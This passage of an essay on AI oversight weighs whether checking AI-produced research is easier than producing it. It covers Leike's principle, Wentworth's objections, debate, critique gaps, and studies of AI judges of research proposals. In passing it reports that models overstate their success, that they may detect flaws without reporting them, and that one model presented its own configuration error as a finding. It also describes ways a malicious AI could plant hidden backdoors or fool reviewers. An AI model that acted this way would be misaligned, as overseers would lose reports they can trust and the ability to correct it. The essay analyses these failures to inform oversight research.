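Much of that agreement would occur by chance. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees that chose at random would agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of papers. The 77% corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.39, close to the 0.41 among the expert writers who judged prose for Chakrabarty and colleagues. By this measure, reviewing research is clearly better than guessing, but about as consistent as judging prose. Each committee would have rejected almost half of the papers the other accepted, though Leike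 reports 94% agreement on accepting the top-rated ones.

Leike grants that these examples don't prove the principle for alignment research. He adds that if such research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else that they had. That would be bad, but it isn't evidence that the principle is true.

He also names exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, a malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. Code may also be harder to check when the reviewer can't safely run it.

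Despite these caveats, the principle shaped OpenAI's plans. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) interviewed Leike about a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to align superintelligent AI within four years by first building a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike again extended the claim to academic research, including alignment research, but said that researchers should test oversight methods by building prototypes. Wei makes a narrower claim, that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve.

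### Which methods need the assumption

Oversight methods need different versions of the assumption that checking is easier than producing. In recursive reward modelling, people judge an AI's outputs with help from other AIs, and their judgments train an AI that can help with harder tasks. Leike says the method relies on these assisted people having an advantage over an AI of similar intelligence, and that it won't work well on tasks where evaluation isn't easier than generation.

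When a model writes critiques, it points out a specific flaw, and a person only has to check whether that flaw is real. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. This works if a false argument is easier to expose than to defend.

Critics of debate have described arguments that are easier to make than to refute. For example, a model can easily claim that a large number is prime, but to refute the claim directly, its opponent would have to find a divisor, which can be extremely hard. Leike answers that people can learn to trust a statistical test for primes. If a model relies on an intuition that it can't support with any such evidence, he would discard its work. This makes oversight safer but wastes some good work.

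With AI feedback, a model's verdicts become training data without a person checking each one, as when Kimi K2 ranked its own responses. Evidence about models' taste applies most directly to this method, because it depends on the model being a good judge. In the other methods a person makes the final judgment, so the model's taste matters mainly if that person follows its advice.

### Wentworth's reply

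The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed the principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). Computer scientists' intuition that checking is easier than producing comes largely from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Wentworth therefore thinks the intuition amounts to saying that verification is easier than generation when verification is easy.

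His counterexample is that it is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a single word and ends. But no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

One commenter objected that this compares the easiest thing to make with the hardest thing to check. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, but deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take precise instruments. The checker can instead ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who orders a program that stops can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop.

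Wentworth replied that this works less well against an adversary, who will look for work that seems obviously fine but isn't. He argued that people can review papers only because nobody expects them to catch every problem. The commenter answered that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work, and that AI could help find the flaws. It is very hard to establish that a program is secure, but usually easy to confirm a security hole once someone points it out.

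Another commenter objected that confirming and fixing one flaw after another doesn't establish that none remain, which people want to know before they run the program. How much this matters may depend on the stakes. A high chance of catching each flaw is enough for a shopping website, where the owner can repair the damage, but perhaps not for a system that could disable its own monitoring.

Wentworth and the first commenter also disagreed about whether some flaws stay hard to recognise after someone points them out. The commenter asked for an example in software. Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples was very weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common. The commenter, who had looked at results from a contest for programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, answered that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks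 once told about them. The commenter added that such disputes can be settled in software, because anyone who claims to have found a hole can attack the program through it.

That reply is convincing for software, but not for judgments of taste. No attack can demonstrate that a research direction is unproductive or that a proof is unenlightening. The person has only the model's argument and must decide whether to believe it.

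Wentworth made a similar point two years later in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which contrasts his views with those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Wentworth expects most objects in his house to have faults he would have paid to avoid but didn't know to look for. A buyer can't even write down a test for which fridge is best by their own long-term values. More computing power wouldn't help, because the buyer can't specify what to compute, and the baker has the same problem with names.

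A commenter defended delegation by arguing that buyers don't need the best possible product. Popular goods often contain clever ideas their buyers would never have thought of, so people gain a lot from them despite limited checking. This seems right for fridges, since a fridge with an annoying shelf still keeps food cold. The argument is less reassuring for alignment research, where the hidden fault might be that the method doesn't work.

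Another commenter suggested looking at evidence closer to alignment than household goods. Alignment researchers have argued publicly and at length for years and still disagree about basic questions, which suggests that people find conceptual arguments about alignment hard to check. The commenter thought Christiano might reply that much more capable AI debaters would do better.

### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

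Saunders and colleagues (2022), whose method for comparing generation with judging appeared at the start, also measured whether a model can explain its judgments. They trained models on critiques written by people, mainly of summaries that answered a question about a passage. Alongside generation and discrimination (their term for judging), they measured critique in the same units, as the average quality of the chosen answer when the choice rests on the flaws the model can put into words. Two differences matter most for oversight:

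generator-discriminator gap = discrimination − generation

discriminator-critique gap = discrimination − critique

Suppose that ordinary answers win 50% of comparisons by construction, answers chosen by the model's scores win 60%, and answers chosen by its stated criticisms win 56%. The scores then raise the win rate by 10 percentage points, but people relying on the stated criticisms get only 6 of those points. The 4-point difference suggests that the model can detect problems that it doesn't report.

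This is why Leike treats the discriminator-critique gap as a rough measure of the information a model has but doesn't express. The measure is rough because a model could score answers well by using a cue such as length, without detecting any particular flaw. The flaw may also be hard for anyone to express, like the part of people's preferences that written criteria missed in Spangher and colleagues' study.

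The results were encouraging for AI-assisted checking. Leike reports that critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone, although the model wasn't better than people at the task. The discriminator-critique gap was smaller than he expected, but it didn't shrink as models grew. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't express as critiques.

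These results call for some caution even for their time. Leike acknowledges that the people may not have been very careful, which would have left easy flaws for the model to find. Finding more flaws also doesn't ensure a better verdict. In Liao and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra's reviews of research paragraphs led it to add many qualifications that gave a careful reader no new information.

The models of 2022 are also far behind current ones, and newer measurements mostly use different tasks. The closest is Deng and colleagues' test on web pages, in which Claude Opus 5 usually picked out the damaged page but seldom gave a complete diagnosis. The two results are in different units, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a discriminator-critique gap in the original sense. Still, a current model can often tell which of two designs is worse without being able to say everything wrong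 with it.

### Checking by running the code

AI agents can be good at checking work when they can run code to test it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 human laboratories ran 936 AI agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. Most of the experiments used small open language models, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

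Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly retracted or amended claims before the study came out, making 32 corrections in total. Maier says the agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code but had few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) similarly describes the research as rigorous but in need of human guidance.

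Measurement can also expose a producer that overstates its success. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training method as good as one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise". That claim is easy to check, because anyone with enough computing power can train a model with each method and compare the results.

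### Where oversight depends on taste

A research manager can't learn which experiment was worth doing just by running the code. Someone still has to choose a direction, decide whether a conceptual argument is sound, rank untried proposals, and notice which of twenty results matters. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* similarly points out that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

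Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Both models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment.

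In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit too low, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the mistake, because the 22% figure was correct and GPT-6 Astra had only misinterpreted it. A reader who knew about the limit could have spotted the mistake, so this case is only partly a matter of taste.

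A second round in November tested newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

That last result looks like self-preference, which would mislead a manager who asked a model to compare its own plan with a colleague's. But Epoch's staff set the standard and judged the work by it, so the result may partly reflect a difference between the models' and the staff's ideas of a good report. Separating a model's preference for its own work from ordinary poor judgment would also require a comparison with substitutes, like the one Roytburg and colleagues used.

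### Judging research proposals

Evidence on research proposals is mixed. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write grant-scale research plans from the titles of projects that the US National Science Foundation had funded. Many of the central ideas could not be tested at the time of writing, because the necessary data or experiments might not exist yet. On the favourable side, they report that model judges agreed with human annotators on 72% to 77% of proposals.

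A model judge therefore supplied the reward during training. It split each proposal into separate ideas and scored them on three qualities:

reward = (distance from earlier work + feasibility + relevance) / 3

The first and last scores are averages over the ideas. The feasibility score is the lowest score of any planned experiment, because one impossible experiment can make the whole project fail. Splitting the question this way probably helps, because a judge can search for earlier papers on a specific idea more easily than it can assess whether a proposal is good.

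Agreement of 72% to 77% isn't directly comparable to the 53.9% that prompted judges averaged on WritingPreferenceBench, though it is far higher. Judges do better when the options differ more, and Kargupta and colleagues report that training raised the originality of proposals by 66.2 points. If a test pairs an ordinary proposal with an unusually original one, agreeing on which is more original may be much easier than choosing between two good proposals. The annotators also couldn't know which research would succeed, so the agreement shows that judges can predict people's opinions of a proposal, which is useful, but not that they can predict its results.

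A much larger survey, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), was less favourable. In it, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own recent papers. They rated each idea's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and how willing they would be to adopt it. Model judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, and giving the judges relevant literature or asking them to act as scientists barely improved agreement.

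Part of this disagreement must come from the scientists. They preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued probability over novelty, so a judge without those preferences would look worse even if it picked better ideas. As with stories, training helped. A fairly small reward model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better than leading models and matched the consistency of human peer reviewers. But it learned the scientists' taste, including their preference for familiar ideas. An overseer who used it to choose research directions might systematically reject unusual ones.

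### Discarding the worst is easier than finding the best

For some research ideas, a judge's verdicts can be checked against whether the ideas work. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, had five models propose methods for 12 scientific tasks, such as plotting a spacecraft's route and predicting brain activity. They ran each proposal's code and recorded its score, then tested whether a judge could discard weak proposals before anyone spent money running them.

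Prompted judges were not very good at keeping the best proposals, whether they scored each one alone, ranked them in groups or compared them in a tournament. Showing a judge four similar proposals with their results didn't significantly help, but training one on the results of 40,733 earlier proposals did. When the trained judge discarded half of the new proposals, it kept 82% of those in the top 5% by performance, compared with the 50% expected from discarding at random.

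Xu and colleagues argue that filtering out bad proposals is easier than picking the best one. A noisy judge is more likely to order two proposals correctly when they differ more in quality, and the best proposal differs much more from a bad one than from its closest rival. In the bell-curve model used earlier, a judge whose scores correlate with quality at only about 0.4 would keep roughly 82% of the top 5% while discarding half of all proposals. If the same judge had to pick a single winner, its recovery would be only 40%.

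This helps a laboratory that can test the remaining proposals. The top 5% of the original proposals would make up 8.2% of those the judge kept, and the laboratory would run half as many experiments. But the judge learned from results on the same 12 tasks that the researchers tested it on. A new research direction has no such results, so the method is hardest to use when a manager is deciding whether to start one.

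Discarding half the candidates is also a poor model of a safety decision. An overseer who has to approve one AI system for release needs to know that it isn't one of the bad ones, and keeping most of the good candidates doesn't ensure that. The overseer may also have only a few candidates, all of which look acceptable.

### How far the evidence on taste carries over

A judge with noisy scores will almost certainly have trouble choosing between two similar research plans, as it does with two similar bakery names, because the difficulty doesn't depend on the subject. Landesberg's warning about overall correlations also applies, so anyone testing a judge of proposals should compare proposals for the same question.

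Errors shared by the producer and the checker may matter more in oversight than in storytelling. Suppose that 10% of an AI's research reports contain a serious flaw, and that a second AI catches 90% of the flaws that testers plant in reports. If it also caught 90% of real flaws, 1% of reports would pass with a flaw. But suppose that half of the real flaws come from beliefs that both models share, and that the checker catches only 20% of these and 90% of the rest. It then misses 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10%, or 45%, of real flaws, and 4.5% of reports pass with one.

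Leike suggests measuring AI-assisted evaluation by deliberately making some responses better or worse. This is a sensible start, but it would not reveal the problem if the planted flaws were all obvious. Jiang and colleagues' models rejected absurd answers but accepted plausible wrong ones of their own, so the planted flaws should include mistakes that models have actually made and missed.

The checker can also be a different model. This removes the higher scores that some judges give their own work, but not the errors that models share. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and were still sometimes unanimously wrong. A checker that can run an experiment or look up a source has an advantage against shared errors, because the result doesn't depend on what the two models believe.

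Many safety questions have answers that someone can test, such as whether an agent opened a forbidden file, whether an exploit works or whether a reported number matches the data. A model's poor taste in metaphors is no evidence that it will get these wrong, which is the main reason not to infer too much from how models judge stories. But it takes taste to decide which tests to run and which unexpected results to pursue, and an overseer who delegates these decisions to a model can end up with many correct answers to unimportant questions.

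People can also learn to judge better with help, but most of the studies of taste tested judges working alone. A critique is most useful when the person can confirm it, for instance by opening the cited file. It is less useful when a model rates one finding as more important than another, because the person may be choosing the more persuasive explanation. Even then, a good explanation could help the person notice a consideration they had missed. Measuring the benefit would require comparing people's choices with and without help against a standard the helper didn't supply, such as later results.

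Oversight could be harder than the evidence on stories suggests, because nobody wrote the stories in those studies to fool the judge. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that rewarding an AI for research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards it for fooling the reviewer. This could happen without the AI intending it, because training on a judge's scores favours whatever the judge overvalues, as it did with jokes and may do with ornate prose. Another commenter thought it was very unclear how serious this would be for alignment research. The experiments on taste can't settle the question, because research offers both more ways to deceive a reviewer and more facts for catching the deception than stories do.

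Research also has a kind of reference standard that stories lack, because researchers who disagree about a method can try it. Later researchers can use the result to train better judges, as Xu and colleagues did. But for a method meant to control an AI more capable than its overseers, the decisive result might be a failure that comes after people have already relied on it.
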